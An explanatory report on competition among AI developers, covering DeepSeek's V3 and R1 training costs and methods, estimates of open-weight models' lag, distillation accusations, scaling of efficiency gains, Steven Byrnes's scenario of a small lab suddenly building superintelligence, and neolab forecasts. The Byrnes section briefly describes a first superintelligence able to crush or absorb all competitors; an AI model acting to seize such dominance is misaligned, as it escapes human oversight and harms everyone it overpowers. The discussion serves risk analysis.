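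V3 was skilful engineering within the existing paradigm. DeepSeek describes it as a transformer, and Google researchers had published work on very large mixtures of experts several years earlier. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) gives an outside estimate, based on known relationships between model size, data and computing, that a model like V3 should take about 2.5 million chip-hours to train, which is close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported.

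### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek worked out the cost of V3 by assuming that an H800 rents for $2 an hour.

| Stage of training | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Learning to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Learning to follow instructions and reason | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

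On DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips, this comes to about 57 days. The company said plainly that the total excluded its earlier research and its experiments with designs, methods and data. The total also leaves out the researchers' salaries and, because it uses a rental price, the cost of buying the chips. In the last stage of training, V3 learned from examples produced by an early R1 model, and the table doesn't appear to include the cost of training that model.

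So $5.6 million is a fair estimate of the cost of repeating V3's final training run for someone who already had the software, the data and the finished recipe. A challenger hoping to leapfrog the leader would also have to pay for failed experiments, so the figure is a better guide to the cost of copying V3 than to the cost of inventing something better.

### How R1 learned to reason

OpenAI had kept the details of o1's training secret, but DeepSeek published its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek took V3 after its main training run, gave it problems in subjects such as mathematics, programming and logic, and had it answer each one 16 times. Right answers scored 1 and wrong ones 0, with a further reward for setting out the reasoning in the required format.

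Training then depended on how each attempt compared with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

In the earlier example of two right answers in 16 attempts, ignoring the reward for format, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. Each right attempt therefore has an advantage of about 2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4. The model becomes much more likely to repeat what it did in the two successful attempts and a little less likely to repeat what it did in the others. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, their rewards are the same and the model learns nothing from that problem. The standard algorithm needs a second model, often about as large as the first, to estimate how well an answer is going. Comparing attempts with each other makes the second model unnecessary.

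Over 10,400 rounds of this training, the model's score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. It also suddenly started using the word "wait" far more often when it reconsidered a step.

The answers from this experimental version, R1-Zero, were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained V3 on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then alternated trial-and-error training with training on more examples. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the competition, slightly above the 74 per cent that OpenAI had reported for o1. DeepSeek later said the extra training cost $294,000, a figure that again excluded the cost of the research behind it.

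DeepSeek had caught up to a level OpenAI had already reached, without leapfrogging it. By publishing its method, DeepSeek gave every larger competitor the chance to use it.

### The reactions of investors, Altman and Amodei

On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell by 17 per cent, erasing about $589 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any American company at that point. DeepSeek was charging about a twenty-seventh as much per output token for R1 as OpenAI charged for o1, and its app topped Apple's American download chart. Investors apparently concluded that AI developers would need fewer chips. By late June, Nvidia's shares had reached a new high.

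Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called R1 impressive for its price, promised that OpenAI would deliver much better models, and added that "we will pull up some releases." Such direct evidence of a leader speeding up because of a rival is rare. DeepSeek had not passed OpenAI, so a leader may hurry even when a follower only gets closer than the leader expected.

It is less clear what OpenAI changed. It released its next reasoning model, o3-mini, four days later, but it had said in December that the model would arrive around the end of January. A company can also bring a release forward by spending less time on safety testing, without speeding up its research. Altman's remark is good evidence of what he wanted to do, or wanted customers to hear, but we can't reliably infer from it how many weeks OpenAI saved.

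Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thought people had misunderstood V3's training cost. In his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he estimated that the cost of training a model of given ability had been falling about fourfold a year. The American models that people compared with V3 were nearly a year old, and he judged that V3 was still somewhat worse, by about a factor of two in computing. V3 should therefore have cost about an eighth as much as they did, or $5.6 million if one of them had cost $45 million. Amodei said Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions of dollars training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so DeepSeek's result was at best in line with the existing trend.

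Amodei had reasons to play down the achievement, since he ran a competitor and was using the essay to argue for controls on chip exports to China. But his main point agrees with the outside check on V3's chip-hours. He also argued that companies respond to cheaper training by spending more, because a more capable model is worth so much to them. If he is right, cheaper training increases chip sales, and investors were wrong to expect a drop.

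### DeepSeek's fourth generation and its rivals

DeepSeek released V4, its first new design since R1, in April 2026. ChinaTalk reports that before the release, the company had a serious training failure in mid-2025, struggled to move its training software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's, and lost researchers to Chinese competitors. Despite its cheap methods, it was also short of computing power and cash, which was the main reason it put off work on generating images and other media.

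V4 didn't close the gap either. Homeland Security Newswire's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports that DeepSeek's own paper placed the model three to six months behind the best models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used private tests and found a lag of about eight months, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. V4 came close to the leaders in mathematics but did worse in cybersecurity, software and abstract reasoning. The Decoder suspects CAISI of a political agenda, although private tests have the advantage that a developer can't prepare for them.

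Several groups have measured how far open-weight models in general trail the best closed ones. The UK government's AI Security Institute estimated the gap at four to eight months in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives Epoch AI's average of about four months and adds an estimate based on data from the testing organisation METR on the length of tasks that models can complete. More recently, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counted the days open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had already reached.

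| Models and measure | Date of estimate | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4, the company's own estimate | April 2026 | 3–6 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI's tests | 2026 | About 8 months |
| Open-weight models, Epoch AI's index | September 2026 | About 4 months |
| Open-weight models, length of task | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 177 days |

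The estimates differ on the trend as well as the size of the lag. CAISI says the gap between American and Chinese models is widening, but on Artificial Analysis's index it has stayed about the same. In Mozilla's analysis, the length of task that open-weight models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. Short trends like these often don't last, so this is weak evidence that open-weight models will catch up.

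Bloomberg Intelligence found the smallest gap, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026). After DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September 2026, the best Chinese model scored 81.1 on the LiveBench tests, against 83.4 for the best American one. The gap had shrunk from 15 per cent to 3 per cent in less than a year, though only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. A gap in points is also hard to convert into months, particularly if the leaders have already solved most of the problems in a test.

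A model's usefulness also matters. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, despite the panic over its release. They rate two open-weight models from 2026 much more highly: GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, which can do many of the programming tasks that Anthropic makes its money from. Chinese developers also kept competing on price. DeepSeek and MiniMax both cut their prices again in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*.

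The leaders were also improving. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI within ten days of one another. A follower has to improve quickly just to stay a few months behind. No open-weight developer has taken first place on Epoch's index since GPT-4 appeared.

### Training on a rival's answers

A follower can keep up by learning from the leader's model. It sends that model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. This can be much cheaper than discovering the same abilities by trial and error. DeepSeek openly used distillation on its own models, training several smaller ones on R1's reasoning.

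American competitors accuse DeepSeek of also distilling their models. OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of this. In February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, but it attributed only about 150,000 of those exchanges to DeepSeek. Around the time of V4's release, the White House's science and technology office made a broader accusation, mainly against Chinese organisations.

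DeepSeek gives a more innocent explanation in *DeepSeek-R1*, which says that V3's main training data came from ordinary web pages and electronic books, and that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. V3 could have learned from these answers indirectly, but DeepSeek says it didn't deliberately include them. This is plausible, because the web contained a lot of such text by 2024, and it would explain why V3 sometimes claimed to be ChatGPT. It doesn't address Anthropic's later accusation, which was about accounts rather than web pages. Most of the public evidence comes from the companies making the accusations, which have a commercial interest in restricting their rivals.

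If the accusations are true, leapfrogging is less of a worry. A follower that relies on the leader's answers will struggle to learn anything the leader's model can't do. In Furukawa's model of trade, a country that only absorbs the leader's knowledge can likewise catch up but never get ahead. Distillation still shortens the lead, so a developer that plans to use its lead to work on safety has reason to prevent distillation.

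### More developers reach a level, and the largest go further

Cheaper training helps large developers as well as small ones, although people often focus on the benefit to small ones. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects. The access effect is that reaching a given level of performance costs less over time, so more developers can afford it. For example, training a program to recognise images with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same amount of money buys a better model, which helps the largest developers build more capable models than before.

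Let *f*ₜ(*i*) be the performance that a developer can get at time *t* by investing *i* in computing. Progress in chips or methods means that

*f*ₜ₊₁(*i*) > *f*ₜ(*i*)

for every level of investment. If everyone has access to the improvement, whoever invests the most still gets the best model.

The table compares three developers with 100, 10 and 1 units of compute. In this example, a new ability, such as writing a working program, appears at 1,000 units of effective compute.

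| Efficiency of methods | Large developer | Medium developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

Each developer eventually gains the ability. By the time the medium developer has it, the large one has ten times as much effective compute and may have further abilities that nobody else has. Pilz and colleagues conclude that the biggest investors in computing will usually be first to discover new abilities, including dangerous ones.

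There are exceptions. Performance may reach a ceiling, as it did long ago for programs that read handwritten digits. The leader then can't use further savings to get ahead, so the others gradually catch up. AGI would be such a ceiling only if a system slightly better than human experts were as useful as a much better one, which seems unlikely. Where rivals compete directly, as in financial trading, even a small advantage in performance may be worth a great deal, which helps the leader. An early leader may also keep its customers after losing its technical advantage, because they have built their work around its products.

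Large developers have other advantages that this simple version leaves out. AI companies' investment in computing rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, and the increase came mostly from the largest companies, so the gap in spending widened. These companies also attract many of the best researchers and publish less than they used to. Pilz and colleagues therefore think that new methods are increasingly concentrated at the leading developers, and that others learn them mainly through leaks, job changes or independent discovery.

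Open-weight models have the opposite effect, because a small developer can start from a model it could not have afforded to train. Governments may limit this access. In *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) report a Chinese proposal from October 2026 that would require companies to get government approval before sharing frontier models abroad, though approval would be automatic for open-source technology. They also describe a US order that restricts federal civilian agencies' purchases of DeepSeek's models.

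### What a cheap method must do to overtake a leader

The performance effect depends on the leader having the new method too. A challenger with a tenth of the leader's computing power can overtake it only if the challenger's method is more than ten times as efficient and keeps that advantage long enough to train a model.

Suppose the challenger's training run lasts six months. With the same method and ten times as many chips, the leader could do the same amount of training in 0.6 months. Let *T* be the length of the run, *n* the month of the run in which the leader learns of the method, and *c* the number of months the leader needs to copy it. The leader finishes first if

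*n* + *c* + *T*/10 < *T*,

which here means that *n* + *c* must be less than 5.4 months. If the method leaks in month 2 and takes three months to copy, the leader finishes after 5.6 months, just ahead of the challenger. If the leader learns of it only when the challenger releases its model in month 6, it doesn't finish until 9.6 months, and the challenger has been ahead for 3.6 months.

The result is the same whether the method is 11 or 1,000 times as efficient, because the leader gets the same benefit once it copies the method. A bigger improvement would give the challenger a better model during those 3.6 months but would not extend them. The calculation slightly overstates the leader's advantage, because it assumes that the leader can free all its chips at once and that ten times as many chips always work ten times as fast.

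V3 fell far short of these requirements. Amodei estimated that its efficiency was ordinary for the time, and DeepSeek published its main methods on release. A secretive company with the same engineers would have been a greater threat only if its methods had been many times better than those the leading companies were already using in private.

### Savings that appear only at large scale

Gundlach and colleagues tested whether efficiency improvements had benefited small developers as much as large ones, and found that historically they had not.

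They began with a small transformer and changed its components one at a time, measuring how much computing each version needed to reach the same accuracy. Most refinements saved less than a factor of two. Multiplying the individual savings, including the one from the switch to the transformer, gave a predicted 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. The measured improvement was only 7.9-fold because the savings overlapped.

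They then trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes. To reach an easy target, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as a transformer. For a harder target, which took more computing to reach, it needed 29 times as much. A transformer without the later refinements showed much the same growing advantage over the LSTM, so the growth came from the basic design.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to a training run of 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a notable model in 2023. The largest models of that year, such as GPT-4, used far more. They also counted a change in how developers divided a budget between a bigger model and more data, which matters more at large scale. Their estimate of the total gain in efficiency since 2012 breaks down as follows:

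| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 |
| Total | About 3,360 |

At a small compute budget of 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain may have been only about 20-fold. Chips would have improved about 32-fold in ten years under Moore's law, the trend for the number of components on a chip to double about every two years.

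An invented example shows why this favours a leader. Suppose a new method makes a training run of 10²² operations 10 times as efficient, and that this gain doubles with each tenfold increase in the run's size. A follower training with 10²⁴ operations would gain a factor of 40, while a leader training with 10²⁵ would gain a factor of 80. If both had the method, the leader's advantage in effective compute would grow from 10 times to 20 times. If only the follower had it, the follower would have four times the leader's effective compute, so its best chance of getting ahead is to keep the method secret.

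Small developers may also have trouble recognising such a method. At only 10²⁰ operations, the saving in the example is a factor of 2.5, which might not look exceptional. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some methods might even do worse than existing ones in small tests but better in large ones. A company with plenty of computing power can run the large tests, but a newcomer that can't may drop a method that would have worked well at scale.

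The same results also offer challengers some encouragement. The transformer alone accounts for 72 per cent of the estimated progress on a logarithmic scale. If most progress comes from rare changes of design, the next one could be large enough to let a challenger overtake the leader. Steady refinement by many companies would offer fewer such chances.

The figures depend on a very long extrapolation. The largest transformers in the experiments had 29 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the number in a leading model in 2023. More careful tuning might also have improved the LSTMs and narrowed the gap. The study doesn't cover reasoning models. The finding that the transformer's advantage grows with scale is much more secure than the figure of 352.

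### Three times a year or sixty

The difficulty of getting ten times ahead in efficiency depends on how fast everyone's methods are improving, and estimates of that rate differ widely. Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), studied hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023 and found that efficiency had doubled every eight months, or grown 2.8 times a year. The reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues gives 2.1 times a year, and Amodei estimated four. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued for a far higher number in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025).

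Much of the difference comes from what they measure. Ho and colleagues looked at how well models predict text, which depends mainly on the first and longest stage of training. Scher used scores on tests of ability, which also reflect later stages, such as the trial-and-error training that produced R1. By one estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite, the change to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in computing for the main training run, though the models cost more to use. Multiplying that tenfold gain by a year of threefold progress gives a thirtyfold gain.

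The measured gain in efficiency also depends on which models are compared. Suppose the first model to reach a certain score needs 1,000 units of computing. A year later, a typical model needs 330 units to reach it, and the most efficient needs 20. Efficiency has improved threefold going by the typical model and 50-fold going by the most efficient one. The most efficient model may also have been trained on a larger model's answers, in which case the 20 units leave out the computing used to train the larger model.

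The choice of baseline can change how much efficiency seems to improve. A mixture-of-experts model needs about half as much computing as an ordinary transformer at any scale, so its advantage over transformers never grows. Compared with LSTMs, however, the same models seem to become 63 per cent more efficient every year because developers keep training larger ones.

If methods become *g* times as efficient each year, a tenfold advantage is equal to

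12 × log 10 / log *g*

months of ordinary progress.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Months of progress in a tenfold advantage |
|---|---|
| 2.1 times | 37 |
| 2.8 times | 27 |
| 4 times | 20 |
| 60 times | 7 |

By Ho and colleagues' estimate, a challenger with a tenth of the leader's computing would therefore need methods more than two years ahead of the leader's. By Scher's estimate, it would need methods only about seven months ahead. The lower rates are probably the better guide to leapfrogging, because part of the higher rate may come from distillation and other ways of following a leader with less computing.

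The same table gives a rough estimate of how long a leader could stop advancing before an ordinary follower with a tenth of its computing caught up. The higher rate is the safer assumption here, since a follower can use every shortcut the leader has made possible. Open-weight developers' actual lag of three to eight months is closer to Scher's figure, but some of them may have more than a tenth of the leaders' computing, and their budgets are also growing.

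## New research labs and the possibility of a small unknown challenger

DeepSeek and its competitors build much the same kind of model as the leaders, so anyone can run the same tests on both and estimate how many months apart they are. Those tests wouldn't work for measuring the progress of a team whose learning algorithm did nothing impressive until it was almost finished. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI modelled on the brain, expects the most powerful AI to come from a team like that.

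Byrnes makes the case in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the first of two essays. A decade or two ago, people who worried about AI often imagined a small group whose system would go from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or months, using very little hardware. Superintelligence here means AI that works things out much better and faster than humans in essentially every field. Most safety researchers now think the small-group scenario is extremely unlikely or already disproved. Byrnes estimates that more than 95 per cent of the people working on AI safety and governance expect language models to lead smoothly to superintelligence, but he doesn't think these models ever will.

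### A brain in a basement

His argument has five steps:

1. Language models will never be able to do certain things that people can, such as founding a company and building it up to $1 billion a year in revenue without help.
2. Some algorithm can do these things, because the human brain does them.
3. Nobody has found that algorithm yet, but a system that used it would need very little computing.
4. Once the new kind of system does anything impressive, it will need very little further research to become superintelligent.
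5. A small group could therefore go from being ignored to being far ahead of everyone before it had released a product.

Byrnes states the first step as a belief and doesn't argue for it. His evidence for the second comes mainly from the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. He describes it as more or less one learning algorithm repeated in about 100 million similar units. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome, so he thinks the algorithm can't be very complicated. The same brain design also let people invent farming, science and rockets, though it didn't evolve for any of them.

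On the third step, he guesses that one gaming graphics chip could both train and run a system with human-level ability. He expects training to take a thousandth of the computing used for language models in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the new system would take about 2 × 10²². DeepSeek's V3 took about 165 times that many.

The fourth step depends on a difference in how the two kinds of system learn. A language model starts by imitating human writing, which makes it useful early but, in Byrnes's view, limits it to roughly what people already know. A brain-like system would have to learn everything from scratch. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. He says most of the work went into reaching the level of a skilled human, and going far beyond that took little more. He estimates that getting from a first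 impressive result to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research, spread over no more than two years. He thinks the paradigm is probably 5 to 25 years away, but adds that nobody knows.

If he is right, the challenger would be very hard to notice but fairly easy to copy. Suppose a leader learned of the algorithm when 30 person-years of work remained, and put 300 researchers on it. If the work divided perfectly, they would finish in about five weeks. Research never divides that neatly, but the work would still be quick if it took several times as long. The leader is therefore in danger if it finds out late, or if being overtaken does lasting harm almost at once. Byrnes expects both, and thinks the first such superintelligence would be able to crush or absorb all its competitors.

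### Would the first version be good enough to notice?

The essay drew a long discussion on the forum LessWrong. One participant accepted that a much better paradigm might exist but thought that people would first build a weaker, less efficient version, which developers could combine with language models or run on more chips to make up for its inefficiency. The participant therefore expected someone with a large cluster to automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip.

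One estimate in the discussion of *Foom and Doom 1* puts the computing a human brain does in a lifetime at roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, which cost about $200,000 in 2025. If the first version of a brain-like system needed a thousand times as much, a training run would cost about $200 million, which a leading developer could afford but a group in a basement could not. At the same price per operation, the finished system Byrnes imagines would cost about $13,000 to train.

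A simple idea doesn't guarantee quick progress, either. The same participant thought a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, though today's models took many years of research. Chess and Go programs also took years to pass through the range of human ability. The participant estimated that even AlphaZero would need 30 to 300 times as much computing to go from skilled human play to strongly superhuman play.

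Others argued that evolution improves brains by small changes, each of which generally has to be useful, so the brain's algorithm probably works in part before all of it is in place. Byrnes replied that a partial version could work and still do nothing that language models don't already do better, so nobody would pay it much attention until it was nearly complete. Much of the disagreement is about whether partial versions would be good at something language models can't do. If they are, leaders will have years of warning, but otherwise they may have only months.

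Another reader pointed out that several newer designs for language models, such as Mamba, perform about as well as the transformer. This suggests that most gains come from scale, whatever the design. But these models all learn from text in much the same way, so they may share a limitation that a brain-like system would not have.

One participant put the chance of an extreme version of Byrnes's scenario at about 3 per cent. In that version, a team with fewer than 32 high-end Nvidia chips goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. The estimate assumes that other groups are not deliberately holding back. If the leader slowed down for safety, a small team would have more time, so 3 per cent may be too low in that case.

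Leaks protect the leader less than they might seem to. Byrnes thinks the research most likely to lead to brain-like AI consists of small experiments whose authors publish their papers and code. The leader's staff could read all of it but would also have to recognise which paper mattered. He compares the new paradigm, shortly before its success, to probabilistic programming, a specialised field that has keen supporters and a few commercial uses but that most AI researchers ignore.

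### How rare sudden jumps are

Byrnes concedes that technologies with great profit potential rarely make a sudden leap that could have happened many years earlier. His counterexamples are wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, a new shape of baseball bat and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction, which is the only one that resembles what he expects from AI.

In 2020, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, published a systematic search for such jumps. It examined 38 technological trends and found ten events that clearly produced more than a century's worth of progress at once, judged by the previous rate. One was the atomic bomb, which released vastly more energy for its weight than earlier explosives. Another was the 1987 discovery of a material that conducts electricity without resistance at much higher temperatures than earlier materials could. The search also found 53 events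 with smaller or less certain jumps. The group had searched for likely cases, so large jumps are rarer in technology as a whole than these numbers suggest.

A challenger could pass a leader that is two years ahead with a jump of slightly more than two years of progress, far less than a century's worth. OpenAI's first reasoning models amounted to well over a year of progress at the previous rate, though hardly anyone would consider them comparable to the atomic bomb. Large historical jumps are good evidence that something as extreme as Byrnes's scenario is unusual, but they are little evidence about the smaller jumps that could also put a challenger ahead.

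The International AI Safety Report, written by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, leaves the question open. The January 2025 edition said that progress in the coming years could range from slow to extremely rapid. The 2026 edition gave a similarly wide range for progress up to 2030, from a plateau to a dramatic acceleration. It said that progress could accelerate if, for example, AI systems speed up AI research, which the leading developers are already attempting.

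### The labs betting on another method

Some of the people looking for a new paradigm are well known. A neolab is a recently founded AI company that puts long-term research before products, often to pursue a different paradigm. Singh reports in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* that The Economist counted 29 of them founded over two years, with $23 billion between them. Fewer than 35 per cent had released anything commercial, and slightly more than half had published code.

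The totals depend on what counts as a neolab. In *The Rise of the NeoLab*, Radical Ventures, which invests in AI companies, counts more than 40 labs and $40 billion in funding over three years. The money is also concentrated. Ámbito's *Neolabs* (2026) cites a survey in which ten labs had raised about $11.6 billion in their latest large rounds. New labs kept appearing after The Economist's count. Noeri, founded by two Stanford professors to build AI that keeps learning while it works, launched in November 2026 with $110 million. At the end of 2026, estimates can't be much more precise than 30 to 40 labs and $23 billion to $40 billion.

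Four of the labs show how different the bets are.

| Lab | Founders | Main idea | Money raised | Results by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence (SSI) | Ilya Sutskever and others, 2024 | Undisclosed | About $8 billion | No models, papers or products |
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun and others, 2025 | World models | About $1 billion | No public model |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver and others, 2025 | Learning from experience | $1.1 billion | No models, papers or products |
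| Flapping Airplanes | Ben Spector, Asher Spector and Aidan Smith, 2025 | Learning from less data | About $1.2 billion | No product |

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, has argued for years that nobody will reach human-level AI by building on language models. One of his reasons is that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world. By his calculation, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in roughly 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data. That is about as much as the text used to train a large language model, but the child learns things from it that the model doesn't, such as how to move around a room and handle objects.

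His other well-known argument is that language models write one token at a time, so mistakes should pile up. If each token has a chance *e* of taking the answer off course, and the model never recovers, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays on course is

(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

If each token has a 1 per cent chance of error, a 500-token answer has less than a 1 per cent chance of being entirely correct. This calculation is weak because it assumes that the model never recovers from an error, whereas reasoning models such as R1 can correct their own mistakes. The argument about data has held up better, because language models' success with mathematics and code is little evidence that they understand objects and movement.

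LeCun's alternative is a world model, which predicts how a situation will change when somebody acts. A robot with a good world model could predict the results of several actions and then carry out the best one. LeCun's designs don't try to predict every detail. If a hand pushes a cup of water off a table, the system should predict that the cup will fall and the water will spill, but not where each drop will land. This plan is about as far from the leaders' usual work as any neolab's, so it would probably be among the slowest for a leader to copy.

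David Silver led DeepMind's work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. He calls human data a fossil fuel and wants AI to learn from its own experience. daily.dev's *Sequoia and Nvidia back David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence at $5.1B* reports that he points to move 37 in a 2016 match between AlphaGo, a DeepMind program, and one of the world's best Go players. Experts first thought the move was a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win.

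Move 37 shows that a system can find ideas that people have missed. AlphaGo had first studied human games, though, while the later AlphaZero learned without them. Go also has rules that settle who won. An attempt to run a business or choose a useful scientific question is much harder to score, and a system that learned only from results might wait months for each one. The leaders already have plenty of experience with reinforcement learning, which reasoning models combine with language models. If Silver succeeded, much of what they know would apply to his approach.

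Flapping Airplanes wants to train AI with less data and computing, which would be an efficiency breakthrough if it worked on a large enough scale. Its more immediate aims are smaller. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*, reports that it has been rewriting the software that runs Nvidia's chips, and that Asher Spector thinks even 10 per cent more performance from each chip would be very valuable. A 10 per cent gain would still leave a challenger with a tenth of the leader's computing far behind. The company also plans to sell its technology to others, and the companies with the most chips would gain the most from buying it.

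SSI comes closest to being a secretive challenger with real resources. Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, told an interviewer that he wanted to investigate some promising ideas, according to Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors* (2026). He hasn't said publicly what most of them are. He also said that AI was returning to an "age of research" after several years in which companies mainly made their models bigger. A leader can watch SSI's spending and hiring, but these don't show whether its method works.

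Some neolabs have stuck with language models, and their results show how hard it is to catch up that way. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released a model that scores about 25 on Artificial Analysis's index. Reflection AI's first model, released in October 2026, scored 30 when the fifth-best model scored 54. Both companies had billions of dollars and experienced staff. A neolab that wants to overtake the leaders therefore has good reason to try another method, although that may well not work either.

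### FutureSearch's forecasts

FutureSearch, a forecasting company that helped to produce the timelines for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid AI progress, has estimated when six neolabs will reach the frontier. *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* defines this as the point when one of a lab's released models enters the top five on a recognised index. A lab that releases nothing can qualify if news reports and independent experts credibly establish that its model is good enough. Each range in the table runs from the date by which a lab has a 10 per cent chance of reaching the frontier to the date by which it has a 90 per cent chance.

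| Lab | Median date | Range | Median computing, end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | April 2031 | November 2027 to July 2039 | 0.29 gigawatts |
| Reflection AI | October 2031 | June 2028 to never | 0.12 gigawatts |
| Thinking Machines | January 2032 | July 2028 to June 2041 | 0.9 gigawatts |
| Ineffable Intelligence | October 2036 | August 2029 to never | 0.16 gigawatts |
| Discovery Loop | January 2038 | June 2029 to never | 0.21 gigawatts |
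| AMI Labs | June 2039 | September 2030 to never | 0.028 gigawatts |

Jeff Dean founded Discovery Loop in August 2026, after 27 years at Google, to automate the cycle of experiments in machine-learning research. OpenAI's Stargate project is heading for about ten gigawatts of electrical power for its data centres, and even Thinking Machines would have less than a tenth as much.

For each lab, the forecasters estimated a range of dates from public evidence about its models, money, chips and staff. They then moved the dates later because established companies are hard to challenge. FutureSearch's published reasoning shows that this adjustment added a few months for SSI but several years for Discovery Loop. The forecasters also considered that a larger company might buy the lab, which is one reason several ranges end in "never".

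These adjustments are hard to check because they rest on judgement and few comparable labs have existed long enough to test them. They may also count the same obstacle twice, since Thinking Machines' low score already reflects how hard it is to compete with the leaders, and FutureSearch also moved its date much later for that reason.

A more serious problem is that the forecasts are about reaching the top five, which means catching up with the leaders rather than overtaking them. A lab with a new paradigm might have no language model to put on an index until it had something far better than the leaders' products. FutureSearch admits that text leaderboards don't capture AMI Labs' work, and that the first sign of the lab's success would appear elsewhere. The late date for AMI is therefore partly a forecast of when it will start competing on language models, which it may never do.

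FutureSearch predicts that OpenAI or Anthropic will have built superintelligence by the time any neolab has "anything serious". Its own numbers make this less certain than it sounds. SSI has an even chance of reaching the frontier by April 2031, and each of the other five has at least a 10 per cent chance by then. If their chances were independent, the chance of all six failing would be at most

0.5 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.30,

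so at least one would succeed with a probability of 70 per cent or more. The chances aren't really independent, but the probability can't fall below SSI's own 50 per cent. FutureSearch expects superhuman AI in about 2031 too, so one of these labs could easily be at the frontier when it arrives.

Nobody can make a forecast like this for a lab they haven't heard of. The six labs in the table are well known because they raised huge sums, but if Byrnes is right, the most dangerous challenger won't need that much money.

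### Who gains when AI does the research

AI systems may soon take over much of the search for new methods. Anthropic and OpenAI have said they are trying to automate AI research. Byrnes expects language models to remain useful tools in the search for a new paradigm, as search engines are, but doubts that they will discover it themselves. If he is wrong, the outcome could depend on who has more automated researchers and what those researchers are working on.

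A newcomer can now use AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks largely on their own, for work that used to require a large staff. The Irish Times' *No employees and prototypes within days* (2026) describes start-ups that do this. Toby Mather, who co-founded a software company, said his team had done in three months what would once have taken 18 months of development. Another founder had a drug in animal testing with no employees. These are founders' own accounts, and building software is easier to automate than inventing a new way for machines to learn.

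Autoscience (2026) announced $14 million for a laboratory in which AI systems propose new machine-learning methods, test them and put the successful ones to use. It says its system wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading conference, and won a silver medal in a modelling competition with 3,300 teams. These are creditable results for a small company, but specialised models for jobs such as detecting fraud are far from a new paradigm. Two former Anthropic researchers founded Mirendil, which also wants to use AI to speed up research, focusing at first on fields such as biology and materials science, according to The Decoder's *Ex-Anthropic researchers launch AI startup Mirendil to tackle scientific research*.

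The leader can run far more agents than any newcomer and can use its best model before selling access to it. It could also refuse to serve a competitor. The newcomer could then switch to an open-weight model, which would be a few months behind, but nobody could take it away.

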